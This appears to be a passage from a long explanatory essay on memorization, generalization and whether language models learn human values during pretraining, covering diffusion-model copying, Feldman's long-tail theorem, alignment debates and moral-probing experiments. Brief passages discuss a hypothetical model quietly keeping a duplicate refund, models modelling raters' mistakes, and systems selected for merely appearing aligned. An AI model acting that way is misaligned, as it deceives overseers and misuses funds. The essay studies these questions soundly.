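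At 512 photographs per step, each photograph had appeared about 150,000 times before copying began. Bonnaire and colleagues showed that repetition alone does not determine when copying starts. They used every photograph in every step, so that after a given number of steps each had appeared equally often, however large the data set. Copying still started later with more data.

They explain this by the shape of the function the model has to learn. A denoiser that fits the training set perfectly pulls every slightly noisy picture towards the nearest training photograph, so its output must change abruptly where the nearest photograph changes. The output of a denoiser that has learned what faces look like in general changes more smoothly. Because of spectral bias, networks learn the smooth function first, much as they learn high-variance directions before low-variance ones.

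Urfin and colleagues worked out the mechanism for very wide networks by splitting what the network learns into independent components, each with its own learning speed. The fast components describe general features of the images, while the slow ones describe differences between noisy versions of the same photograph. The slow components exist only because training pairs each photograph with many noise samples. This kind of memorization therefore requires repetition, even though the number of repetitions doesn't explain the delay.

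In one experiment, researchers generated faces using different numbers of components, starting with the fastest. With few components the faces were blurry, with more they were sharp and new, and with all of them they reproduced the training photographs. In an ordinary network trained on 256 photographs, suppressing the slow components prevented copying for all 10,000 training steps and did not worsen the loss on new photographs. About half of the images from the unmodified network were copies.

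A model can also be too small to copy its training photographs. If the number of photographs exceeds a threshold that depends on the model, the model cannot represent the abrupt function that copying requires, so it generalizes however long it trains.

### Why the order differs

The two orders are compatible if memorization and generalization proceed at different speeds and the faster one appears first. Three conditions affect which is faster.

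More data favours generalization in both settings. Larger primes eliminated consistent grokking, and more photographs postponed copying. With too few photographs, diffusion models should start copying before they generalize. Based on Bonnaire and colleagues' figures, the threshold is about 330 photographs, where 300 steps per photograph equals 100,000 steps. Urfin and colleagues saw such a reversal in a simplified model, which began to copy small training sets before it could produce plausible faces.

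In modular arithmetic, increasing model size speeds up memorization more than generalization, so large models memorize first. In the diffusion experiments, doubling the network's width halved the time to memorize and the time to generalize, and the order of the two stayed the same from 1 million to 16 million parameters. The difference may come from what each model has to store. An answer in modular arithmetic is a single number of about 7 bits, while copying a face requires an intricate function of about a thousand pixels.

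Both kinds of model saw the same examples many times. Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have little opportunity to memorize it.

Morris and colleagues found that memorization gives way to generalization as the data set grows. They compared models trained on different amounts of text, so the finding is about data set size, not successive stages of one training run.

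Large language models are pretrained on far more data than they have the capacity to memorize, and little of it is repeated. They should therefore learn general patterns first and memorize mainly passages that are repeated or very unusual. This is consistent with results from Morris and colleagues on membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a text was in the training set. They predicted its success from the ratio of capacity to data, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three data sets and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Their formula implies that, for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, a standard loss-based test does no better than guessing on an average text.

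However, individual examples can differ from the average. A famous quotation may appear thousands of times in a corpus whose other sentences appear once, so a model could memorize the quotation while still learning grammar.

### When memorizing single examples helps

Memorization can improve predictions on new data. Feldman (2019) proved this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for classifiers whose data have a long tail. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but probably would not have done so without it. The memorization score is the difference between the two probabilities, so if the chance of a correct answer is 95% with the example and 20% without it, the score is 0.75.

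Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize birds from n photographs. The photographs fall into many subpopulations, such as a particular species seen from below, and some subpopulations appear only once. A photograph that appears alone might come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all bird photographs, in which case similar ones are likely to turn up later. Or it might be an extreme oddity that will never recur. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a classifier that ignores the oddities must also ignore many useful examples.

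Feldman expresses the cost as

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the model gets wrong).

τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If 50,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law and the training set has n = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that memorizes none of these examples has to guess on an additional 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%, of new cases. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of these guesses are right, so the error rate is about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

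The best learner will memorize some wrong labels. If an unusual photograph is labeled "heron" and no similar photograph has a different label, "heron" is still the best guess when most labels are correct. In a common subpopulation, the learner could detect the error from the other examples.

The argument depends on several premises, and memorization may bring little benefit when one of them fails.

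- **Some subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n.** If every subpopulation is either common or far rarer than this, the single examples are nearly all oddities, and ignoring them costs almost nothing.
- **The learner doesn't know the frequencies.** If it did, it could memorize the useful examples and skip the rest.
- **Other examples don't reveal the label.** When a general rule predicts the label, the learner can get it right without memorizing.
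- **Learning one example improves predictions on similar ones.** Otherwise, memorizing the example helps only if exactly the same example appears again.
- **The observed label is more likely to be right than any other.** With very noisy labels, memorizing can make predictions worse.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting experiments on images and text but questions how far proofs based on single examples apply to typical data sets. Feldman describes how he and Zhang tested the theory directly. Accuracy fell when they removed memorized images from the training set, and they found many pairs in which one unusual training image helped the network recognize a similar test image.

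Restricting memorization has also hurt rare classes. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained with a penalty that stopped it from memorizing. It failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images, while its accuracy on more common classes sometimes rose and sometimes fell. This is consistent with the theory, although the penalty may have blocked other learning too, and 80 images is far more than one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features it has memorized separately.

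Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but a similar distinction applies to text. If an article gives the year a small museum opened, memorizing the year helps predict any later text that mentions it, whereas memorizing the article's exact wording seldom helps predict anything except another copy. An ideal learner would keep many facts like the year even after seeing them once. A language model with 0.017 bits of storage per token cannot store most of them, which raises its loss mainly on the long tail.

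## Whether likelihood training should favour or neglect human values

Researchers can measure a model's loss on a fact such as a founding year, which takes up a token or two. Human values have no fixed place in a text because they show in what people recommend, condemn, choose and leave undone. Whether a model learns them early, late or poorly therefore depends on what counts as learning them.

### Four senses of value-relevant behaviour

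Value-relevant behaviour is conduct or judgement that reveals or depends on what people consider good, bad, owed or forbidden. Suppose a shop gives a customer 50 euros too much in change. A model could learn four things relevant to this case.

1. **Stated norms** are the rules people profess, such as "give back what isn't yours".
2. **Judgements of cases** take the details into account. People may think less badly of a customer who noticed the mistake only after a two-hour drive home.
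3. **What people do** includes how many customers return the money, and under what conditions.
4. **How the model itself acts** matters when a company lets it manage purchases and a supplier refunds the same order twice.

A model can have any of these without the others. It might recite the rule, which is a common phrase, and still ignore the two-hour drive. It might judge the case as people would but predict that nearly every customer returns the money, when half keep it. It might get all of this right and quietly keep the second refund because its developers rewarded it for low spending. A ten-line accounting program that reports duplicate payments acts honestly without any knowledge of norms.

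Likelihood training directly affects the first three, since people write down rules, verdicts and accounts of what happened. It affects the model's own actions less directly. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that a pretrained model outputs what it predicts will come next, whereas brains keep predictions and desires separate. A base model handling purchases would therefore tend to act like whoever seems to be writing the log. It would report the double refund if the earlier entries read like a careful bookkeeper's, and might keep the extra money if they read like a swindler's.

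### How much people talk about values

The utility rule implies that models learn human values early if people discuss values everywhere, values are fairly simple, and knowing them helps to predict much else. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith similarly argues that current AIs need to understand concepts like "helpfulness" and "honesty" at "a very early stage". Carlsmith infers this from what the training data contains and gives no learning times.

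People overestimate how much they talk about morality. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), 581 people estimated that, on average, 21.5% of their conversations touched on it. Trained students then read 50,961 transcripts of daily life, recorded in snippets by a phone app from 542 other people, and found moral content in 4.7%. A computer analysis of 111,886 Facebook posts found it in 2.2%.

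The coding was fairly generous. "I love you" counted as care, and "That looks disgusting" as a remark about degradation. But all the recordings came from convenience samples of Americans, including cancer patients and people who had recently separated. Small talk is also not a good sample of a training corpus, which also contains novels, court rulings, advice columns, and a great deal of code and product descriptions.

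Even 2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be plenty, since that is 300 billion tokens, as much text as DeepMind used to train Gopher. But a model has to learn morality as many separate items, from "stealing is wrong" to the duties of a trustee who discovers an old error in the accounts, and these differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude. The premise holds for common norms, but we can infer little from it about the rest.

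### How simple values are

In their essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who also worked on the experiments with altered airplane photographs, stressed that the innate drives behind human values are relatively simple. Byrnes agrees, and guesses that the part related to compassion would fit into some hundreds of lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are. But adult preferences are more complicated than the innate drives. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is complicated even if the innate reaction that makes babies laugh is simple.

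Byrnes was discussing training on human feedback, but the point also applies to likelihood training. Text records the judgements of adults, which drives, culture and experience formed together. A model has to fit those judgements, and the short program that helped produce them is useful only if training can find it. Similarly, a very short program can generate digits that look random and are nearly impossible to predict.

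Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, defends the opposite premise in its entry *Complexity of value*. The entry argues that what we want AIs to want is complicated "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense", meaning that no short program specifies it. *But exactly how complex and fragile* describes a second worry that usually goes with this one, that if a description of a good future is even slightly wrong, most of the futures that fit it would be worthless.

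Complexity in this sense doesn't prevent a model from learning human values. Nobody can write down a definition of a human face either, yet image generators learn faces from photographs. But models tend to learn intricate patterns late and use more capacity on them. The fragility of human values makes this worse, because the details a model learns last, or never, could be the ones that matter.

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how values could be complicated in themselves and still have a simple representation inside a model. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything about the trees, yet nothing in it would correspond to "tree" without a long and difficult translation. Neural networks also learn only to predict, but researchers often find a single neuron or direction in them that responds to trees.

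Wentworth argues that networks lack the capacity to track molecules, so they have to summarize. Useful summaries keep information that affects things far away, such as the presence of a tree, and drop details that don't, such as the exact pattern of its bark. Wentworth calls these summaries natural abstractions, thinks that "human" is one, and expects people's values to be part of it, roughly as branching patterns are part of "tree". He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

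On this account, limited capacity helps because it forces a model to form general concepts instead of storing particulars. But it also makes the model drop whatever is rarely useful. A small model could learn a workable concept of fairness but lack the capacity to learn the cases where fairness to one person conflicts with fairness to another.

Reward models provide some support for Wentworth. Developers use them to score answers during post-training, and they are often just a small layer on top of a pretrained language model. This works only if the language model already contains accessible information about what people approve of. It doesn't show when the model learned that information. A reward model that scores ordinary answers accurately can also still fail on unusual ones, which training rewards an assistant for finding.

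A model may also have no single mechanism for human values, as may be the case with planning. A model has to settle on "accountant" before it can correctly write "an", and it has to settle on a rhyme before it can write the line that leads up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) suggests that a small model may learn to do the first and not the second because choosing between "a" and "an" affects its loss more and it lacks the capacity for both. It would then have some planning abilities but no unified planning mechanism. The experiments covered only one family of models. If values work the same way, a model could handle promises well and inheritance disputes badly, and a test of one would be a poor guide to the other.

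### What values help to predict

Much of what people write makes sense only if you know what the people involved want. For example, a father whose child has gone missing doesn't finish his lunch, and a witness who loves the defendant may lie. A model that represents such concerns can use them to predict novels, letters, news reports and transcripts, and under the utility rule a shared feature gets credit for its combined benefit across all of these.

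Variety in the data strengthens this argument. A model trained only on encyclopedia articles could do well with word patterns and never represent the people who wrote them. If we add tweets, diaries and court records, a model that relies on word patterns must learn new ones for each source, while one that represents people needs only modest additions. At some point, representing the people takes less capacity than learning all the separate patterns.

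How soon that point comes is uncertain. Likelihood training favours a grammatical paragraph that makes no sense over a sensible one with broken grammar, and there are many local patterns to learn. A model could use much of its capacity on the names of small towns, or on reproducing people's typing errors, before understanding motives improves its predictions. Branwen's argument about the last fractions of a bit, described above, is also consistent with this.

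Representing bad values also helps a model predict text. To predict what a confidence trickster will write next, a model has to represent what the trickster wants and which scruples the trickster lacks. As it gets better at this, it can continue the writing of more kinds of people. The argument therefore supports the claim that models learn early what various people value, but it gives no reason for a model to favour good values.

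### From knowing values to acting on them

Nate Soares made the best-known objection to Pope and Belrose in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), after skimming their essay. Soares accuses them of conflating the claim that an AI will be able to figure out what people want with the claim that it will care. Soares considers the first obvious and says the hard part is getting the AI to care. Even perfect imitation of someone's thinking might not be enough. An AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann might apply his habits of thought to its own situation, notice that it isn't human, and start to ask what its own motives are.

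Pope replied in the comments that this missed the essay's point, which was about the order in which models learn concepts and how easily those concepts come to guide decisions. Pope argued that human values are easy to learn, internalize and "hook up to decision making", so a model that grows in capacity should become aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilization.

The two sides disagree mainly about that middle step. Likelihood training connects a model's concept of values to its output because the concept helps the model predict what a given writer would do next. A feature representing "this person would find that cruel" can be learned early, be strong and be used constantly without making the model avoid cruelty. Pope's claim about order could therefore be correct for the first three senses of value-relevant behaviour and wrong for the fourth.

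Wentworth treats whether a model acts on human values as a separate question from whether it learns them, and considers it much less likely. After pretraining, developers train the model on data that is only a proxy for what people want, such as ratings. The model can fit this data by using the representation of human values that it already has, or by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. The first outcome requires data that is good enough to point at values but too noisy for the model to work out how the raters produce it. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

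If pretraining has produced a simple representation of values, Wentworth gives the second step a 10% to 20% chance. Multiplying by 70% gives 7% to 14%, which matches the overall estimate of about 10%. Wentworth suggests maybe half that for the long run. These were one person's guesses in 2020. Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is that developers unintentionally select a system for looking as if it works.

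The utility rule makes the window a little more plausible than Wentworth's account alone does. If a broad concept like honesty explains most of the ratings, and the raters' quirks explain a small remainder, a model with limited capacity should use the concept first. But the rule also suggests that the window closes as models grow, because a larger model can fit the quirks too.

Even so, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that pretraining matters because what a model reads about AI systems at that stage shapes its own behaviour. It also cites Ji and colleagues' finding that language models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining. Early habits may therefore be hard to remove, which helps if they are good, but they may not be.

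### Rare but grave conduct

One reason to expect neglect is that likelihood training weights every token equally, regardless of what is at stake. In a story where someone discovers a colleague's crime and has to decide whether to report it, only a word or two may reveal the decision. Such words are so rare that a model can lower its average loss more by getting very slightly better at predicting commas than by learning to predict these decisions.

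Extra capacity may not help much with such cases. Huang and colleagues also varied how steeply the frequencies of their artificial tasks fell off. When frequencies fell steeply, wider networks used the extra width to learn finer features of the most common tasks before they learned the rarer ones. If moral situations in text are as unevenly distributed, a larger model might refine its understanding of everyday politeness well before it learns about dilemmas that most people face at most once in a lifetime.

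However, the relevant frequency is how often conduct appears in text, and grave conduct appears there far more often than in life. Murder is common in crime novels, newspapers and court reports, so a model probably sees many examples of people doing terrible things or condemning them.

Writing about wrongdoing is selective, though, because writers prefer dramatic cases to typical ones. A clerk who slowly talks himself into approving false invoices makes a duller story than a poisoner, so there may be few detailed accounts of how that happens. The argument requires examples to be rare in the text, which is more likely for undramatic kinds of serious wrongdoing and undramatic ways of resisting them.

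### What people leave unwritten

A large part of decent behaviour is restraint, which text corpora rarely record. Someone who walks past an unlocked bicycle and leaves it alone, for example, has nothing to report.

People also convey values without naming them. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* examines conversations between children and their caregivers. Parents often tell a child that something is dirty without expressing any moral concern, and the researchers count these remarks as a possible early basis for ideas about purity. A transcript preserves the word "dirty" but not the parent's tone of voice or whether the parent pulled the child away.

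This differs from underfitting, because a model can only underfit text that exists. More parameters or more passes through the same corpus won't supply the missing conduct, but new kinds of data might.

Indirect evidence fills part of the gap. If everyone stole unlocked bicycles, nobody would write indignant posts about it, so the posts imply that most people don't. A good enough predictor could infer what people take for granted from what they find worth mentioning, but training rewards this long inference only where it improves the prediction of actual text. The gap should therefore hurt predictions of what people do more than knowledge of the norms they state, since people state norms because others might break them.

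### The robot that can only stack slowly

Likelihood training is a kind of imitation. An appealing argument for the safety of imitation is that an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that "never does anything you wouldn't do". In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano concluded that this idea fails when the AI cannot copy the user exactly.

In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, whereas it can fail exactly as the person does. Christiano argues that, by many natural standards, the robot would imitate the person most closely by always failing.

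Let q be the probability that the robot stacks, so that it fails with probability 1 − q.

**Suppose slow stacking can never pass for the person's success.** The chance that the robot and the person do the same thing is then

0.05 × (1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0. The reverse divergence, KL(robot‖person), also favours failure. It is infinite whenever the robot stacks at all, because the person never stacks slowly, and 4.3 bits if the robot always fails. Likelihood gives no verdict. The robot assigns zero probability to fast stacking, so its loss is infinite for every q. If we set that common penalty aside and compare only the loss on the person's failures, q = 0 wins here as well.

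**Suppose instead that a slow stack passes for a fast one with some small probability e**, perhaps because the stopwatch is unreliable. The robot now produces an apparent success with probability q × e. Its average log-likelihood on the person's behaviour is

0.95 log(q × e) + 0.05 log(1 − q) = 0.95 log q + 0.05 log(1 − q) + 0.95 log e.

The last term doesn't depend on q, so it doesn't affect the best choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.95/q = 0.05/(1 − q), so q = 0.95. The robot should try to stack 95% of the time, whether e is one in ten or one in a billion. With e = 0.01, a robot that does this has a loss of 6.6 bits per trial. One that stacks only 5% of the time has a loss of 10.4 bits, and one that always fails has an infinite loss.

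| How we score the robot | Slow stacking never passes | Slow stacking passes 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person | Always fail | Always fail |
| Reverse divergence | Always fail | Always fail |
| Likelihood (forward divergence) | Infinite loss whatever it does | Stack 95% of the time |

The chance of a match favours failure until e exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. Above that, it favours stacking every time. Reverse divergence still favours failure as long as some slow stacks don't resemble anything the person does.

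Language models are normally in the second situation, because their final layer gives every token a probability above zero. Suppose a model can copy people's careless judgements exactly but their careful ones only clumsily. Likelihood training would still push it to attempt careful judgement about as often as people manage it. An objective closer to reverse divergence could push it towards the careless judgements it can copy well. This assumes, as the robot example does, that how often the model attempts something can vary independently of how well it does it.

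The safety guarantee fails under either score. In about 94% of its trials, the robot that maximizes likelihood visibly does something the person never does. This is welcome when the task is stacking blocks, and Christiano notes that we wanted slow, successful stacking all along. In other tasks, clumsily imitating people's successes could be worse than accurately copying their failures.

A score that accounted for how similar two actions are would also avoid the problem, since stacking blocks slowly is more like stacking them quickly than like producing a heap. That similarity is easy to measure using time and position. For moral questions, however, deciding which wrong answer is closest to the right one already takes moral judgement.

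Christiano later said that the argument was mostly motivated by the case of imitating an amplified agent, which is a person helped by AI systems. Developers train a model to imitate the person and the helpers working together, then use the new model as a helper in the next round. The behaviour to copy gets more sophisticated each round, so a model of any fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. Christiano also listed other reasons why a robot might not learn the right behaviour, including too little data and training that gets stuck, and acknowledged that not all of them would lead it to copy the failures.

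Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take a more favourable view of imitation. They examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is flawed. One of the six is Christiano's, but it is a different argument, made in 2016. Their basic point is that imitation learning optimizes a system to be indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target. The block-stacking robot has the same target but can't reach it, so the two positions are compatible. Which one is relevant depends on how closely a model's capacity lets it match human behaviour, and in which situations.

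### Three patterns in competition for room

Invented numbers can show how the considerations on both sides combine. Suppose three patterns compete for space in a model:

- the common judgement that it is wrong to break a promise to a friend
- a fine distinction between staying silent about a fact and using silence to mislead
- the year in which a small museum opened.

The table gives the utility of each and the saving per bit of capacity. Nobody has measured any of the figures in it.

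| Pattern | Times it matters per billion tokens | Bits saved each time | Utility (bits saved per billion tokens) | Capacity needed (bits) | Saving per bit of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common judgement | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Fine distinction | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 20,000 | 0.0001 |
| Museum's opening year | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |

The common judgement ranks first by both utility and utility per bit. The fine distinction has more utility than the museum's opening year, but the opening year is worth 200 times as much per bit. A model with a cutoff of 0.01 would therefore store the year and drop the distinction, although confusing the two kinds of silence could ruin someone.

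The result depends heavily on the 20,000-bit figure, which assumes that the model has to build the distinction from scratch. The model may already represent what people know, intend and would want to be told, since all of these help to predict ordinary conversation. If the distinction needs only 50 further bits to combine them, it saves 0.04 per bit, which is more than the museum saves. The two are equal at 100 bits. In this setting, then, the disagreement about whether values are simple is about how many further bits a model that already understands people reasonably well needs to represent a fine moral distinction.

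The result also depends on the assumed saving of 0.2 bits. People often disagree about fine distinctions, and where they disagree about a case, much of the surprisal on the verdict is irreducible. Learning the distinction would then reduce the loss only slightly, so likelihood training would only weakly favour learning it.

Frequency is the easiest figure for developers to change. If the distinction takes the full 20,000 bits, it would match the museum if it mattered 2,000 times per billion tokens instead of 10. With one 200-token passage per occurrence, that would take about 400,000 tokens per billion, or 0.04% of the corpus. The hard part would be knowing which distinctions to write about.

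## What pretraining teaches about moral judgement

Base models contain a good deal of information about common moral judgements, but they often fail to give those judgements when asked. Researchers learned this by examining the models' internals and by trying different ways of eliciting answers.

### Reading moral content inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents a sentence as lists of numbers, which researchers can reduce to a single list h. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one property of the sentence from that list. A probe for moral content calculates

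score = w·h + b

and labels the sentence moral if the score is positive. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples, leave the language model unchanged, and test the formula on new examples. If the probe works, the property corresponds to a direction, w, in the model's internal space.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes averaged about 95% accuracy in an OLMo-2 base model with about 1.5 billion parameters. But a classifier that only counted words, without a language model, reached 86%, so most of the probes' success could come from vocabulary.

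A harder set of 200 pairs used milder words whose moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on three of the four kinds of pairs and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the key words. The probes reached 85% and word counting only 60%, so the model does combine words into something like moral meaning. A general sense of pleasant and unpleasant may explain part of this, since many of the key words, such as "safe" and "hurt", also differ in pleasantness.

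Even a perfect probe shows only that someone can read the information from the model. The model might not use it when answering. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Separate directions for separate moral concerns

In psychology, moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five foundations in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. They wrote roughly 200 short scenarios for each foundation, averaged the model's internal states over them, and subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction for that foundation. They then tested the directions on human-labelled Reddit posts.

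All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, so post-training isn't needed to produce it. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation outscored a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time, against 50% by chance, even though the researchers used the best layer for each combination. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the strongest separation overall, so separation didn't simply grow with model size. Post-training strengthened the directions in some models and weakened them in others.

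Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the model's internal state while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows the directions can influence answers. It doesn't show how much the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added a sixth foundation, liberty, and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and topic, so the moral directions are distinct but related. This may be partly because moral sentences tend to be emotional, which the experiment did not control for.

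The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, and the most regular pairing, care with sanctity, crosses the two groups. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the test could never have given a p-value below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model relates moral concepts as its training text does. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on the mismatch with the theory and on a plausible reading of the care–sanctity pairing.

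Dilemmas bear on the previous section's question of how much extra capacity a fine moral distinction needs. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on scenarios in which two moral foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions of the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Much of the remainder probably reflects a difference in style, since the dilemmas were written as small stories and the single-foundation examples as plain statements, so the result may not mean that dilemmas need many features of their own.

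### When moral information appears in training

To find out when a model acquires this information, Reblitz-Richardson ran probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2's training (about 76 billion tokens). The table shows when probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, first reached 70%.

| What the probe detects | Step at which it reaches 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy of word counting |
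|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning from context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical errors | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

These results don't establish that the model learns morality before grammar. The order exactly matches how well word counting does on each set of sentences, so it may only reflect how easy each set is to separate. The method also puts grammar at a disadvantage because it averages the model's internal states over all the words of a sentence. This discards much of the information about word order, and many of the errors involved word order.

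The test on unfamiliar kinds of pairs is a better measure of moral meaning. Accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, then changed little. By step 9,000 the model had been trained on about 19 billion tokens, less than 1% of its full training text. The relations between the six moral directions also formed early. Their average similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.34 by step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 as the directions became more distinct.

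These experiments show when models learn moral vocabulary and some simple moral meaning. They don't show when models learn moral judgement, because neither tested the model's own verdicts. They also didn't test facts or reasoning, so they can't show whether moral judgement comes before or after those. Information can be readable inside a model long before it guides the model's answers. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with larger OLMo-2 models, the true sizes of countries began to determine answers only after hundreds of billions of tokens. A finished base model's ability to judge cases doesn't show when it acquired that ability. To find out, researchers would have to ask for verdicts, facts and inferences at the same checkpoints and score them in the same way.

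One experiment also suggests that repeating moral rules may do little to teach a model about morality. Starting from step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained one copy of the model on fables and fairy tales, one on sentences like "Stealing is wrong", and one on writings by Darwin. The loss on the moral rules fell from 5.5 to 1.0 as the model memorized their pattern, but probes for moral content scored 74% to 75% on all three copies. Random noise destroyed the moral information somewhat more easily in the copy trained on rules, though that difference was barely significant after a correction for scale.

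### Judgements that a base model doesn't volunteer

A base model's answer to a moral question may be a guess at what some unknown writer would say. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether base models can make better moral judgements than they give when asked directly. They used four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo-2 13B. Some questions came from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgements from crowd workers. A typical question is whether it is true that "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."

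Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has the base model label the questions without seeing any human answers.

1. Give a few questions random labels, true or false.
2. Pick another question, show the model the questions labelled so far, and take the label that it finds more likely.
3. Resolve contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being true.
4. Keep a change if it makes the labels easier to predict from one another. Occasionally keep one that doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

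When asked directly, the smaller Llama base model did only slightly better than chance on 2,024 questions from Norm Bank, and the larger one got about 75% right. The chat versions of both scored about 8 percentage points higher, and the Mistral and OLMo-2 chat versions also did somewhat better than their base models. But with the labelling procedure, every base model reached at least 81% and did better than its own chat version, even when the chat version was given many examples with human answers.

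The gap was also large on ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios. On questions of everyday morality, the procedure raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral's from 67% to 96%. The gains were smallest on utilitarian questions, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two experiences. The smaller Llama model rose from 52% to 60% on these questions, and the larger one from 76% to 82%.

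The procedure adds no human answers, so the information that separates right from wrong answers must come mostly from pretraining. Low scores on direct questions are therefore poor evidence that a base model has underfitted common morality. But the high scores may partly reflect memorization, because both benchmarks were public before the models were trained. The benchmarks also test easy cases. ETHICS includes only scenarios on which most annotators agreed, so a model could do well on it and still lack the fine distinctions that likelihood training rewards only weakly.

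A third test shows how the wording of a question can mix up norms with facts. Alizadeh and colleagues used statements from an earlier project, Delphi, that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". They counted how often a model failed to affirm the right. The failure rate was 12% for base models, 10% for chat models and 4% for self-labelled answers. All three rates fell when the statement said that people "should have" the right. The researchers treat failures as social bias, but some could accurately describe a world in which many people lack these rights.

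### Uneven judgement across languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on moral dilemmas in six languages. The most informative benchmark uses verdicts collected separately from speakers of each language, so poor translation can't explain the results. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

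| Language | Agreement with its own speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The Hindi score is very low. On yes-or-no questions with both answers equally common, a model that always output "yes" would score 0.33. The models also had to reason step by step in each language, so weak Hindi could lower the score even if they had learned the relevant norms. The pattern fits the idea that models learn less from languages with less training text, but the experiment doesn't separate moral knowledge from general fluency.

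The models' reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts did. In explanations from one Qwen model, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was most common. The moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas were poor predictors of the models' choices. For example, how much these people valued care had no significant effect in any language. Models may therefore apply much the same moral reasoning in every language instead of learning each community's own.

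Farid and colleagues also traced answers from a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to its public training text. Across more than 26,000 English answers, only about 3% of the tokens were in passages that matched a training document word for word, and correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text about equally. The matching web pages were usually in the same language as the answer, with the lowest share, 85%, for Spanish.

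This is good evidence that the model doesn't copy its moral arguments, but much weaker evidence about where its verdicts come from. A matching phrase doesn't prove that the document containing it influenced the answer, and a norm learned from thousands of differently worded texts would leave no match.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

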